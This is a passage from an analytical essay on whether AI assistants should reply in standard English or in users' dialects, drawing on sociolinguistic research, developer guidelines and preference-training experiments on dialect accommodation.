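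This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of homogenization. If a few more people say *delve*, English speakers' word choices become slightly more varied, unless the word displaces others or nearly everyone adopts it. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer. Some podcasters may also have improvised from chatbot-written notes, which the classifier could not detect.

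In an experiment with 496 people, participants tended to reuse a chatbot's words after talking with it. They played a picture-guessing game with the chatbot without being told that it would consistently use one of two synonyms, such as *mug* instead of *cup*. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

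People pick up words from one another about as much as they did from the chatbot, but the pattern of contact is different. Someone who talks to ten friends hears ten vocabularies, while millions of people talk to the same few models. Yakura and colleagues compare this to early broadcasting. In their simulation, a source connected to many people spread a word much further than an equally persistent speaker with ordinary connections. The simulation shows how such an effect could arise but doesn't measure its size in real life, and the experiment can't show whether participants still used *mug* the next day.

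Other results suggest that people mostly keep their own style. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people used a chatbot to find an embassy on a map. About half had a friendly chatbot and the rest had a terse one. The friendly chatbot wrote longer, more positive messages, but its users did not. A measure of overall style also showed no convergence.

Derner and colleagues did find links in 15 of 37 narrower categories of words. For instance, users used more numbers in conversations where the chatbot did. But the chatbot was answering the user, so either could have influenced the other. The task lasted at most eight minutes, and the two chatbots differed in tone, not dialect.

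These findings are compatible. Participants in the picture game had to name an object the chatbot had already named, whereas someone looking for an embassy can type "what next?" however chatty the replies are. People may readily adopt a particular word while keeping their way of putting sentences together. If so, an American default would be more likely to make a British user say *elevator* than to make an AAE speaker add *-s* to verbs. That prediction is untested, and hearing *lift* from people nearby could weaken the effect on the British user.

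### What television did to dialects

Television brought standard speech into homes for decades, which makes it a useful precedent. In *Talk the Talk?*, an essay for PBS, the linguist Jack Chambers argues that the media spread words and phrases but don't change sound patterns or sentence structure. One of his examples is inner-city African Americans, whose speech remained untouched although they averaged eight hours of media a day.

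Later work complicates this view. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013) studied two pronunciations associated with London that were spreading quickly among working-class teenagers in Glasgow: *think* as "fink", and *milk* with a vowel in place of the *l*. Teenagers who were strongly engaged with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London, used them more.

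Television was one of several influences, and not the strongest. Stuart-Smith (2017), in *Bridging the gap(s)*, reports that the surrounding sounds in a word mattered most, followed by taking part in local street culture. Engagement with the television soap *EastEnders* came third, ahead of contact with friends and relatives in England. The sample was 36 teenagers and 12 adults from one district. For a related change, pronouncing *brother* as "bruvver", the link with television disappeared when the researchers left out one boy who used the new form unusually often.

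The teenagers weren't simply copying the show, either. They used the new pronunciations more than its characters did, and in different patterns. They also found it very difficult to imitate the characters when researchers asked them to. These pronunciations are nonstandard, so television was helping one working-class accent influence another, not moving Glasgow speech toward standard English.

Stuart-Smith cites research that linked watching telenovelas with greater use of standard verb forms in Brazilian Portuguese, so Chambers's rule has at least one apparent exception. This is the closest parallel to losing a dialect's grammar, and verb forms also account for much of the difference between AAE and standard English. But the link is a correlation, and people who wanted to sound more standard may also have watched more telenovelas.

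Broadcasting seems to have changed vocabulary much more easily than grammar or pronunciation. Stuart-Smith notes that English dialects appear to have grown more diverse during the twentieth century, even as radio and television became widespread.

Chatbots could have more influence than television because they reply. Linguists generally accept that dialects change when speakers adjust to one another in conversation, and they doubt television's influence in large part because viewers don't converse with it. But most chatbot conversations are typed, so they carry no accent, and a user can write *who keep dragging me* and still get useful advice. A person can also write standard English to an assistant all day and speak AAE at home. A dialect loses speakers when people stop using it with each other or stop passing it on to their children, and a change in how they write to software would not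 show that either had happened.

### Would answering in dialect preserve it?

An assistant that answered people in their own variety would make its replies more diverse across communities. Within a community, it might make them more alike. Suppose that one AAE speaker uses *ain't* in 1 percent of sentences and another uses it in 9 percent. These invented figures show how often an assistant would use it under three policies:

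| | Reply to the first speaker | Reply to the second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English for everyone | 0% | 0% |
| One version of AAE for all AAE speakers | 5% | 5% |
| Match each person's own usage | 1% | 9% |

A model that answered everyone who speaks AAE in the same version of it would keep the dialect distinct from standard English but erase differences among AAE speakers. Dialects vary by region, age and situation, and a model could easily lose that variation. It may also use AAE features in the wrong proportions, as Gemma did in its simulated interviews.

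It is harder to predict whether speakers would pick up the model's version. The picture game suggests they might adopt some of its words. The example of the Glasgow teenagers suggests that a community reshapes what it borrows, and AAE speakers can learn from family and friends as well as software. The risk seems greater for people who have little other contact with a variety, such as the grandchildren of emigrants, because they would have less to compare the model's version with.

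People began to avoid *delve* once they associated it with AI. If chatbots used *finna* or *lah* heavily, some speakers might drop those words for the same reason, and an attempt to support a dialect would have made part of it sound fake. This is speculation, but both words are tied far more closely to a speaker's identity than *delve* is, so speakers may have more reason to care who else uses them.

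The written record may be more vulnerable than speech. Developers train new models on text from the web, so later models could learn how people talk from dialect that current models wrote. Yakura and colleagues warn of a similar loop for language in general. Web text in AAE already seems to include many imitations by people who don't speak it. Developers could try to keep model-written dialect out of their training data, but they would first have to distinguish it from dialect written by its speakers.

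## Should a model keep one standard or answer in the user's variety?

An assistant could write standard English for everyone, answer people in the variety they use, or let them choose. Supporters of all three policies agree that an assistant should understand dialect, and few people would object if it wrote *colour* to a British user. The supporters mainly disagree about whether it should use dialect grammar in its own replies when the user hasn't asked for it.

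Smith and colleagues conclude in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that no single behavior is correct, because every choice favors some speakers and harms others. That seems right overall, but some narrower questions have fairly clear answers.

### Requests that need different answers

An assistant needs to understand dialect under any of these policies. If a user writes that her sister *be canceling*, the assistant should know that the sister habitually cancels. Ugwuanyi's *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* cites a 2024 test by Lin and colleagues in which almost all the models reasoned less reliably when the questions were in AAE. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

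Regional spelling is nearly as easy. British and American spellings are both standard, so an assistant can match them without implying anything about a user's race or class, and a wrong guess does little harm. If it mistakes a user in Lagos for a Londoner and writes *colour*, that is still the spelling she uses.

An assistant can also be informal without writing in dialect, which would mean borrowing a community's grammar. It can still misjudge how casual to be. For example, someone who swears about a canceled budget may not want to be sworn at.

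Drafting is different because the words go out under the user's name. If the theater user asks for a text to her sister, standard English might sound unlike her, much as autocorrect mangled the texts of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed. Having a machine write AAE for her would hardly seem like appropriation. For an email to her boss, she may well prefer standard English, as most people surveyed by Sandoval and colleagues did for email autocomplete.

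Most of the arguments below are about the remaining case, where the assistant uses dialect grammar in its own voice, as in "Since the budget been canceled, look for a free show."

### The case for one standard

People can read a common standard across regions and generations. Smith and colleagues criticize it as a default, but they note that its advocates have long credited it with helping people understand one another, simplifying administration and widening access to education. A user can forward a reply in standard English to her boss or to a cousin abroad without rewriting it. Developers also find one variety easier to test than many.

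With a single standard, the assistant also doesn't have to guess who the user is. A few missing *-s* endings could come from an AAE speaker, someone learning English, or someone typing in a hurry. If the assistant replied to a learner in AAE, the learner might copy it into an exam.

An assistant that never writes AAE can't write a mocking version of it. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) classifies stereotyped or offensive AAE from a model as a representational harm, meaning harm to how people see a group. The paper cites earlier research on how stereotyped AAE from people who don't speak it can perpetuate racial divides.

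The most serious argument for keeping to standard English is about power. In a 1988 essay, *The Silenced Dialogue*, the American educator Lisa Delpit argued that schools and workplaces follow the codes of people who already have power, and that teachers should explicitly teach those codes to children who don't learn them at home. She didn't think the arrangement was fair, but she thought pretending the gatekeepers don't exist would keep many students from getting past them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes standard English gives people daily practice in reading the variety that employers reward.

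Delpit's essay supports a standard default less directly than it seems to. She criticized teaching that left children to absorb the rules for themselves, and an assistant that writes "who keeps" without comment leaves users to do the same. She also admired a teacher in Alaska who taught formal English alongside her students' own village English and treated both as valuable. An assistant modeled on that teacher could write either variety and would explain the difference when asked.

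Many educators accept home dialects in some settings but teach standard English as "appropriate" for school and work. In *Undoing Appropriateness* (2015), Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa argue that this compromise leaves the hierarchy intact, because only one group's home English is considered suitable for settings such as job interviews. They also doubt that learning the standard brings the promised rewards, since prejudiced listeners can hear mistakes in a Black or Latino speaker's English even when it is standard. In *Linguistic Justice* (2020), April Baker-Bell criticizes lessons that tell Black students to code-switch to avoid discrimination. In her view, such lessons treat the students' language, rather than racism, as the problem.

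A defender of the standard can accept nearly all of this and still argue that someone applying for a job tomorrow needs a letter that works now, and that some protection from prejudice is better than none. This is a strong argument for writing the letter in standard English, but a much weaker one for giving the theater advice that way, since no employer will see it.

The intelligibility argument has a similar limit. Publishers need a standard because they print one text for many readers, but an assistant writes each reply for one reader, who has just shown which variety she uses. Smith and colleagues add that AI could translate between varieties, so everyone wouldn't have to converge on one. A user who got advice in AAE could have it in standard English seconds later. Defenders of a single standard can answer that most AAE speakers learned to read in standard English, so they may find it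 easier to read. This is plausible, and participants in the video experiment often called the standard agent easy to understand.

Smith and colleagues also cite research on American classrooms, where Black students felt compelled to adopt standard English, which affected how they expressed their identity, how well they did and how they saw themselves. But an assistant doesn't grade its users, so its replies may have a much weaker effect than years of being graded on language at school.

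### The case for answering in the user's variety

Supporters of accommodation want assistants to move toward the user's way of speaking, as people do with each other out of courtesy. Most of the commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested already did this to some extent for British users, but hardly ever for AAE speakers.

Using one standard for everyone also treats users differently, because only some get replies in their own variety of English. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) that AAE can't be separated from its speakers, who are mostly Black Americans facing racism, or from the beliefs about language that help justify racial hierarchies. On this view, a developer who considers AAE unfit for an assistant's replies is also judging its speakers, perhaps without meaning to.

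Some evidence suggests that users feel this. Ugwuanyi cites a 2025 study of synthetic voices by Michel and colleagues, who found that users from the Global South often felt alienated by the default accents. The study's title quotes the complaint "It's not a representation of me". However, the study was about accents, and people may feel more strongly about those than about written grammar.

Dialect speakers also do extra work. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed AAE speakers about language technologies and described the "invisible labor" these speakers did in changing their speech so that the systems would understand them. Smith and colleagues call doing this with chatbots "digital code switching". They note that code switching for other people takes a psychological toll, and that researchers still need to find out whether it does so online.

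However, most of this work comes from being misunderstood. If an assistant understood AAE perfectly, its users would have no need to switch, even if it always replied in standard English. Reading those replies is probably a small burden for people who read standard English all day. The evidence about switching is therefore mainly a reason to improve comprehension. Supporters of dialect replies have to rely more on what a standard reply implies about the user's own English.

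A chatbot's default style can also harm people who already write similarly. In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word *delve* in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, in a post that drew more than 17 million views. According to Ugwuanyi, Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, and that foreign professors already tended to suspect African students of cheating. Some commentators then blamed Nigerian English for ChatGPT's fondness for the word, but in a large collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found *delve into* most often in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in Nigeria or Ghana.

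This is a drawback of giving chatbots a single style, but replies in dialect could cause the same problem. If chatbots wrote a lot of Nigerian English, readers might start to suspect that anything written in it came from a chatbot.

Smith and colleagues also raise the main objection to accommodation. People often switch into a dialect to show that they belong to the same group as the listener. An assistant doesn't belong to any group, so its use of the dialect can look like appropriation. Scholars have called white performers' use of African American English (AAE) "linguistic minstrelsy". If an assistant used a dialect, a company would profit from it while the dialect's speakers had no say. Smith and colleagues give the example of a "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT, which often produced AAE and presented it as youth slang.

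Supporters can reply that the standard isn't neutral either. An assistant is neither a white professional nor a Black teenager, yet it normally writes like the professional. Smith and colleagues ask whether a "view from nowhere" is possible. This is a fair point, but adopting the standard is still different from adopting AAE. Schools urge everyone to use the standard, and nobody accuses outsiders of stealing it. AAE speakers have been denied jobs and housing for using the same forms they have seen outsiders profit from.

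Models may also imitate a user's variety badly. Ugwuanyi describes a test in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which Nigerian academics don't normally use for abstracts. Newer models may do better, but better imitation would reduce only the mockery, and it could make appropriation and impersonation easier. Smith and colleagues mention Russian misinformation bots that posed as Black people online.

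### The case for letting users choose

AAE speakers disagree about whether they want an assistant to answer in the dialect, so it makes sense to let each of them decide. An assistant that waits for a user to ask for AAE doesn't have to guess at their background, and its use of the dialect is at least invited.

Even supporters of one standard have good reason to honor a user's request for replies in their dialect. Smith and colleagues point out that restricting a model to prestige varieties would avoid some appropriation, but would serve AAE speakers who want replies in AAE worse than standard speakers, who get replies in their own variety without asking.

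Some people who ask for a dialect won't speak it themselves. A novelist might want dialogue, and a scammer might want to pass as a member of the community. The assistant can't check who is Black, and trying to would be offensive. It can still refuse a request to deceive people, whoever makes it.

A weakness of this policy is that many people never change a default. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), a study of an American company, Madrian and Shea found that far more new employees joined the retirement plan once the company enrolled them automatically, even though they could opt out. The effect might be smaller here, because retirement savings are easy to forget and a user sees the assistant's English in every reply. But the developer still has to choose a default, and if it is standard English, only dialect speakers have to ask for their own variety.

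The developer could ask all users which variety they prefer when they first open the app. Asking only people who seem to write in dialect would be worse, because the question would reveal a guess about them. For example, someone who asked about theater tickets might be asked in return whether they would prefer African American English.

Someone also has to decide which dialects to offer. Blodgett and colleagues quote an account of a team working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for Apple. An employee asked about AAE, and his boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." Even a well-meant list of dialects would have to treat AAE as a single dialect, although it varies by region and age.

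Instead of choosing a dialect from a menu, users could describe their habits ("use *y'all* and keep it casual") or paste in a few of their own texts. This would suit individuals better than a dialect label, but it may not work well with every model. OLMo-2-7B barely increased its use of AAE when told only to match the user's style.

Smith and colleagues would give communities more say in the decision. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned nonprofit in New Zealand. It collected more than 300 hours of annotated recordings from Māori speakers, used them to build speech recognition, and set its own rules for protecting the data. In Iceland, the government worked with OpenAI, and 40 volunteers helped train GPT-4 in Icelandic. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how much Icelandic speakers share in the financial benefits.

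This would be harder for AAE, which has no government or language academy to negotiate for it. A panel of speakers would be choosing a default for many people who disagree with it. But a panel could judge whether an optional AAE mode sounds right and let each user decide whether to turn it on.

### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It has a rule about languages but none about dialects.

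By default, Claude is supposed to answer in the user's language, even if the operator (Anthropic's term for a business that deploys Claude) wrote its instructions in another. Operators can stop users from changing the language. In one of Anthropic's examples, an operator tells Claude to use only formal English, and then a user writes in French. If Claude can't tell whether the operator cared about the formality or the language, it might answer formally in both English and French.

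A standard English reply to the AAE theater message would satisfy this rule, because both are English. Nigerian Pidgin is a harder case, because the rule would call for a reply in Pidgin if it counts as a separate language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did use some Pidgin in the October 2026 test, though the constitution may not have been the reason.

Askell and Carlsmith also write that Claude can be more playful in casual conversations and more precise in technical ones, much as people adjust their "style, language, or content depending on who they are speaking to". This is close to accommodation, but they are explaining how Claude's character can stay the same while its tone changes, and they don't tell Claude to adopt anyone's grammar.

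But in another passage, Anthropic warns Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution would be a reason not to infer someone's race from a missing *-s*, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant was to keep a consistent accent in spoken conversation by default instead of mirroring the user's. It was to change accent on request, without exaggeration or stereotypes. This rule did not address written dialect.

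When a company has no rule for written dialect, its training data largely determine which variety the model answers in, even if nobody at the company considered the question.

### The theater message under each policy

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. If 1,000 AAE speakers sent the theater message, and their preferences matched what Sandoval and colleagues found for personal assistants, about 327 would want a reply in AAE without having to ask, 288 would want standard English regardless, 337 would want a switch, and 48 wouldn't mind.

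No policy pleases a majority, so the default depends partly on which mistake is worse. Assume that the people who want a switch have one and are equally happy with either default. Let an unwanted AAE reply be $k$ times as bad as an unwanted standard reply. The total harm is then

$$288k \ \text{ if the default is AAE}, \qquad 327 \ \text{ if the default is standard English}$$

The totals are equal when $k$ is about 1.14, so the standard default does less harm if an unwanted AAE reply is more than 14 percent worse than an unwanted standard one. It seems likely to be that much worse, because it can feel like mockery, while an unwanted standard reply is familiar and perhaps a little cold. The survey was small, so the true threshold could be well above or below 1.14. Some real senders wouldn't speak AAE, which strengthens the case for a standard default.

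The policies look different if the user then asks for help with writing. In the table, the assistant is assumed to start in standard English under user choice.

| Request | One standard | User's variety | User choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about the budget | Standard English, possibly informal | AAE, using forms from her message | Standard English until she asks for AAE |
| A text to her sister | Standard English, which she may have to rewrite | AAE | AAE if she asks for it or supplies some of her own texts |
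| An email to her boss | Standard English | AAE if the assistant follows the writer, standard English if it follows the reader | Standard English unless she asks for something else |

The last row shows a problem with always copying the user's variety. The email is to her boss, so an assistant following accommodation theory would normally write it in standard English, as would an assistant that kept one standard. Supporters of one standard could also make an exception for the text to her sister, since those words are the user's and not the assistant's.

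With those exceptions, the policies differ mainly over the advice. Plain, fairly informal standard English looks like the safer default there for now, as long as the assistant understands her AAE and switches readily when she asks. The case for this default would be weaker if assistants could write AAE that its speakers liked.

### Where the positions really part

Several of the remaining disagreements are about facts, and different kinds of evidence bear on each:

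| Question | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Does an AAE reply come across as respect or mockery? | AAE speakers' reactions to well-written replies to their own messages |
| Does constant standard English lower people's opinion of dialects? | Changes in users' attitudes over months or years |
| Do people learn the standard by reading an assistant's replies? | Tests of their own writing before and after |
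| Would people use a language setting? | How many change it, compared with how many say they want something different |

The case for one standard would be weaker if AAE speakers consistently took dialect replies as respectful, and the case for accommodation would be weaker if years of reading standard American English didn't affect what people thought of AAE.

Other disagreements are about values. Delpit puts more weight on getting today's students past the gatekeepers, while Flores and Rosa put more on challenging the gatekeepers' judgment. People who agree on the facts may still have to choose between helping people meet an unfair standard and refusing to reinforce it. For a job application, most people would probably want the help first. A user who wants private advice about theater tickets has no gatekeeper to satisfy, so Delpit's reason for using the standard hardly applies.

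People also disagree about who has the right to decide. Smith and colleagues object that a few companies, which answer to shareholders, now make these choices for everyone. Letting users choose gives individuals more control but leaves the community with little. One AAE speaker may ask for replies in AAE while another thinks no company should sell such replies. A developer who grants the request sides with the individual who asked. Using AAE is easier to defend in a private conversation, which the other speaker never has to read, than in an advertisement for the assistant.

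## Can training teach a model to match a user without overdoing it?

Training can make a small model use some of its users' dialect without adding dialect for everyone else. Kou and colleagues did this with OLMo-2-1B, but the replies had far less AAE than the users' messages did, and some dialect remained even when a request called for standard English. The same method barely changed a larger model. For a user who knows she wants replies in AAE, an instruction in the prompt takes less work than training and is easier to undo.

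### Pairs that always favor dialect

The released preference data contain almost no dialect, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Kou and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and repeated its DPO stage with 120,000 of the original comparisons plus some new ones. Each new comparison had a request in AAE or Singlish and two replies with the same content, with the preferred reply in the user's variety and the rejected one in standard English. Control models got the same number of extra pairs, but with both replies in standard English.

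Software generated the dialect text, using only some of each variety's features. The main test counted the features it had left out, so a model could not score well by memorizing the ones in the training pairs. Another test used Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which did not appear in the pairs. The Appalachian half of that test is fairly easy, because the software's rules for Appalachian English overlap with its rules for AAE.

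The table shows the convergence ratio for the held-out features (0 means no matching).

| Extra pairs | Share of all pairs | Ratio with dialect pairs | Ratio with control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.001 | – |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.047 | 0.005 |

Matching hardly changed until dialect pairs made up a third of the data, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would rise steadily with the number of pairs. They added the one-third level after registering their plan. All four training runs at that level beat the controls, but one gained 0.090 and the others only 0.023 to 0.030.

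The gain had side effects. Depending on the run, replies to standard English users picked up between 0.10 and 1.06 trained dialect features per 100 words, while the control models added none. Singlish replies had between 1.07 and 9.47 times as many trained features as the users' own messages. At the top of that range, someone who used one Singlish feature in a 50-word message would get about nine in a 50-word reply. AAE replies had too few trained features, at 0.17 to 0.47 times the user's rate.

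The overshooting makes sense because the preferred response in every one of these pairs is the one with more dialect. None of the pairs penalizes excessive dialect, and none includes a request in standard English.

### How calibrated pairs work

Kou and colleagues then designed "calibrated accommodation pairs", which penalize too much dialect as well as too little. Each set starts from one request in two versions, dialect and standard:

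1. The model answers the standard version. This is the standard reply.
2. Software measures how densely the dialect version uses the trained features.
3. It rewrites just enough sentences of the standard reply to come as close as possible to that density, without exceeding 1.25 times the user's. This is the matched reply.
4. It rewrites every sentence it can. This is the exaggerated reply, which stays in the data only if it has at least twice as many features as the matched one.

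The theater message has three AAE features in 46 words (*keep*, *been canceled* and *y'all*), or 6.5 per 100 words. Here is an invented set of replies to it:

| Reply | Text | Features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Your sister keeps inviting you, so talk to her first. Tell her the budget has been canceled. You two can still go out. The library shows free movies. The theater sells cheap seats on Tuesdays. Ask your boss when the money comes back." | 0 |
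| Matched | "Your sister keep inviting you, so talk to her first. Tell her the budget been canceled. Y'all can still go out. The library shows free movies. The theater sells cheap seats on Tuesdays. Ask your boss when the money comes back." | 7.3 |
| Exaggerated | "Your sister keep inviting you, so talk to her first. Tell her the budget been canceled. Y'all can still go out. The library show free movies. The theater sell cheap seats on Tuesdays. Ask your boss when the money come back." | 14.6 |

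(Unlike the study's software, the example counts missing *-s* endings.)

These three replies give three kinds of training pair, in the ratio 2:1:1:

| Name used here | User writes | Winner | Loser | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pair | AAE | Matched | Standard | 30,000 |
| Restraint pair | AAE | Matched | Exaggerated | 15,000 |
| Standard-user pair | Standard English | Standard | Exaggerated | 15,000 |

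The matching pairs are meant to teach the model to use some dialect, the restraint pairs to stop at the user's level, and the standard-user pairs to answer everyone else in standard English. But a model could satisfy all three kinds by ranking the lightly dialectal reply first, the standard one second and the exaggerated one last for every user, because no pair prefers the standard reply to the lightly dialectal one for a standard English user.

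The software also often missed the user's density of dialect features, because many replies had too few sentences where a feature would fit. Only 39 percent of the matched replies came within 25 percent of that density, and on average they had too little dialect. The exaggerated replies were also less fluent, judging by the probabilities the SFT model assigned them, so a model might learn to avoid them partly because they are clumsy.

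### What the calibrated pairs achieved

Kou and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B with 60,000 calibrated pairs and tested it on 300 new requests. These are the averages over three runs for the calibrated pairs and four for the others:

| | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence, held-out features | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Convergence, held-out varieties | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.155 |
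| AAE in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singlish in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for standard users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.4% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

Convergence on the held-out features was 0.173 above the controls (plausible range 0.138 to 0.207), which is about how strongly the base version of the same model matched British spelling. Standard English users got no detectable extra dialect. Scores did not fall on a test of school mathematics or on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

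Kou and colleagues set five criteria before seeing any results. The method met the criteria for convergence and instruction following but missed the other three.

One of those required the replies to match the user's density more closely than the one-sided replies did, in both varieties. For AAE, they were no closer. For Singlish, they looked much closer, but the one-sided runs varied so widely that the difference was not statistically clear. The balance between the varieties may not be stable. In a pilot run, the model reproduced 0.50 of the user's density for AAE and 0.26 for Singlish, almost the reverse of the final pattern.

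Another criterion was tracking, or whether the model uses more dialect when the user does. Kou and colleagues wrote each request at two densities of Singlish. For every extra Singlish feature per 100 words in the request, the reply gained only 0.19 per 100 words. The method failed this criterion because training on the one-sided pairs scored 3.61. That is a strange standard, since perfect matching would score 1 and 3.61 reflects overshooting, but 0.19 is also far below 1. The model seems to have learned to add a modest amount of Singlish for Singlish speakers, largely regardless of how much they use.

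The last failure would matter most to users. After the instruction "Please answer in Standard English", replies still had 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, or about two in a 300-word letter. The control models' replies had none. A user who asked for help with a job application would have to find and remove those features, and might miss some if they didn't know the standard forms well.

On Qwen3-8B, a larger model from Alibaba, the calibrated pairs raised convergence by only 0.017, short of the 0.02 minimum that Kou and colleagues had set. One-sided pairs raised it by 0.154, so training could change the model, but the calibrated pairs had little effect. The cause could be the model's size, its family or the training method. The researchers updated all the parameters in OLMo but only a small set of added parameters in Qwen. Annotators also checked 20 replies from each version of Qwen for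 exaggerated dialect and found none in either, so this check could not distinguish the two methods.

### Which pairs did the work?

Kou and colleagues also removed parts of the recipe one at a time. All the figures below are differences from the controls.

| Version | Held-out convergence | Extra features per 100 words, standard users | Extra features per 100 words after a request for standard English |
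|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| No restraint pairs | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
| No standard-user pairs | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Matched replies at 1.5 times the user's density | 0.340 | −0.01 | 1.61 |
| One-sided pairs, rebuilt | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |

Calibrated pairs help by limiting how heavily the model uses dialect, not by raising convergence more. Their apparent fourfold advantage over the original one-sided pairs is misleading because the software that made the original pairs had a formatting problem. One-sided pairs from the repaired software (last row) raised convergence slightly more than the calibrated pairs did, but the model trained on them wrote Singlish replies with more than ten times the user's dialect density.

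Removing the restraint pairs more than tripled convergence, but the model then used over seven dialect features per 100 words when asked for standard English. Removing the standard-user pairs nearly eliminated the gain in convergence, which is surprising because the preferred response in those pairs is always in standard English. One possible but untested explanation is that the matching pairs increase dialect use and the restraint pairs reduce it, so the two roughly cancel unless some requests written in standard English teach the model to base the choice on how the user writes.

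In another variation, run only once, the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the matched replies and then ran DPO with the control pairs. Matching did not increase, and the IFEval score fell by 5.9 points. They conclude that the gain comes from comparing replies rather than imitating them. But DPO on standard data reduces matching in most of the models they studied, so the DPO step may have erased what the model learned from imitation. Testing the model before DPO as well would show whether this happened.

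### Teaching a model one variety

Imitation seems to work better when the later training also rewards dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They first continued each model's pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 of the varieties in the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries.

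They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each target variety on replies that software had converted to it, and compared three ways of pushing the copy further. One was DPO, with the dialect reply as the winner and the original as the loser. The others, GRPO and GSPO, are forms of reinforcement learning in which the model writes four replies to a prompt and training favors the ones that score above the group's average. (GRPO adjusts individual tokens and GSPO whole replies.)

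Indian English markers in the models' writing stayed close to zero after the extra pretraining, then rose sharply with the fine-tuning on dialect replies. The pretraining corpus is mostly formal and semi-formal text, so it may not have contained much dialect grammar.

Painter and colleagues also describe a gap between understanding and producing dialect. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged the sentiment of 81.5 percent of Indian English texts after fine-tuning, and 81.0 to 82.6 percent after the three further methods. But those methods changed how the models wrote, so a developer who tested only understanding would have missed the change.

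The reward for GRPO and GSPO came mainly from a classifier that estimates the probability $p_i$ that each of a variety's listed features occurs in a reply. The dialect part of the score was

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

It made up 80 percent of the reward, and measures of whether the reply kept its meaning made up the rest. Like the one-sided pairs, this score always rises with more dialect. The result was different, though. GRPO raised the score the most, but on two of the three models it produced the fewest markers that an independent program could find:

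| Training | Llama: reward score | Llama: markers per 1,000 tokens | Qwen: reward score | Qwen: markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 2.34 |
| DPO | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 2.32 |
| GRPO | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| GSPO | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Painter and colleagues attribute this to the feature list, which linguists compiled to record what occurs in each variety, not what makes it recognizable. The scoring formula may also have contributed. Suppose the classifier gives each of the 38 listed Indian English features a probability of 0.10. Raising all of them to 0.15 increases the score from 1.57 to 1.90, while raising just one to 1.0 increases it only to 1.74. A model could therefore score higher by sounding slightly odd throughout than by using one clear Indian English construction.

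Two speakers of each variety judged which replies from Llama sounded more dialectal. Excluding ties, they picked the fine-tuned version over the ordinary chat model 84 percent of the time for Indian English and 87 percent for Northern British English, but only 48 percent for Australian English. They did not consistently pick the GRPO-trained version over the fine-tuned one.

This is decent evidence that fine-tuning makes two of the varieties recognizable, but two judges per variety are too few to rank the training methods. The published figures for agreement between judges also look wrong. For Indian English, 84 percent of the votes that weren't ties comes to 36 of 50 votes, so the two judges must have agreed on at least 11 of the 25 prompts, or 44 percent, but the paper reports 28 percent.

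The judges also rated only how dialectal the replies sounded, not whether they liked them. One Indian English reply began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". A reader could easily recognize the dialect and still find the reply insulting.

The prompts in this training stayed in standard English, and each copy of the model learned to write its variety for everyone, so nothing taught a model to respond to the user's own English. To match users this way, a developer would need one copy per variety and some way to decide which user gets which copy.

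### Training dialogues with two styles

The calibrated pairs use the same dialect features for the user and the assistant, although the linguists who advised Oh and colleagues ruled out many of a variety's features for assistants. Their DialectLLM method builds that distinction into the data:

- **Word lists.** Two language models search the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling, a third checks them, and speakers of each variety rate how common they are. A rating of 4 means that the software always applies the change, 3 means 60 percent of the time, 2 means 30 percent, and 1 means never.
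- **Standard dialogues.** A model writes conversations of one to eight turns around a word that varies, such as *umbrella*. In half of the designs the user says the word, and in the other half the user describes the thing and leaves the assistant to name it.
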